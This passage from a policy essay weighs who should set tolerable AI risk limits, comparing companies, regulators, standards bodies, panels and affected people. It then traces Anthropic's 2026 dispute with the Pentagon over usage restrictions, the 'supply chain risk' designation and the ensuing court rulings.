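| Who decides | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountable to | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Know their own models best | Profit from loose limits | Mainly their owners | Days |
| Regulators | Rely on companies for much of their data | Governments also want growth and military power | Legislatures, courts and, indirectly, voters | Days for an emergency order, years for a law |
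| Standards bodies | Strong on measurement, weaker on values | Large companies may dominate | Mainly their members | Years |
| Stakeholder panels | Broad but uneven | Members have competing interests | Whoever appoints them | Probably months |
| Affected people | Know the harm at first hand | May not pay for the safeguards they want | Themselves | Depends on when someone asks them |

Companies' main advantages are knowledge and speed. Few regulators could have reacted to Astra as quickly as OpenAI did. But OpenAI then judged for itself that its safeguards were good enough, and few people trust companies with that kind of judgement. According to Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. In the Australian survey, 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

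Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. They point out that whoever sets them must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how to treat uncertainty about both, and how much the cost of safeguards should count. Elected governments have the best claim to make those choices for everyone, because voters can remove them and courts can review what they do.

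That claim is weaker when a government acts without a published standard. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, explain that officials feared a jailbreak could unlock the models' hacking abilities, which Anthropic disputed. The government acted within days of the models' release and later lifted the restrictions, but it gave no clear process or standard of evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell what limit the models had exceeded.

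Standards bodies are better suited to specifying tests than to choosing the acceptable result, and the EU's committee has left that choice largely to providers. Panels and affected people can contribute more to that choice. Their lack of technical knowledge matters less when they decide what failure rate to accept than when they estimate the rate. But a panel that can only advise is easy to overrule, as happened in Amsterdam. Ziosi and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out how to make such participation change what organisations do about risk. Frontier AI also affects almost everyone, so somebody has to choose who speaks for them.

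In the most defensible arrangement, a legislature or regulator would set the tolerable risk and publish its reasons, after hearing from a panel that included the people most exposed. Companies would supply the data, and accredited outsiders, whom the surveyed experts preferred as verifiers, would check it. Companies could set stricter limits of their own unless the government objected.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

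In early 2026, the US government objected to Anthropic's limits on the use of its model Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the later court opinion to describe what followed.

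| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demands that the company accept the clause by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth determines that the use of Claude in the department's systems is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
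| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The government's central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations, according to the summary in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026). There is also a democratic argument for the government's position, which is that an "any lawful use" clause lets Congress and the courts, rather than an unelected company like Anthropic, determine what the military may do with AI.

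Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says he did not provide the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

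The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The Pentagon can surely decline to buy a product if the terms don't suit it, and Anthropic can decline to sell. Labelling Anthropic a security risk goes further, because it also affects whether other contractors can use Claude in the Pentagon's systems.

Anthropic's two prohibitions should also be considered separately. A developer is well placed to judge whether its model is reliable enough to choose targets without a human, but it has no special knowledge of how much surveillance Americans should tolerate, which is a question for Congress. Deferring to the law, however, protects people only where the law has kept up with technology. For example, American agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records on a scale that legislators may never have considered.

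The courts have disagreed so far. The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a security risk of the kind covered by a 2018 procurement law. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full appeals court is likely to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not yet decided when Morse wrote on 20 November. Even a win for Anthropic would not establish who should set prohibited uses, because the case is about the secretary's powers over procurement. Congress could settle much of that question by writing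 limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.
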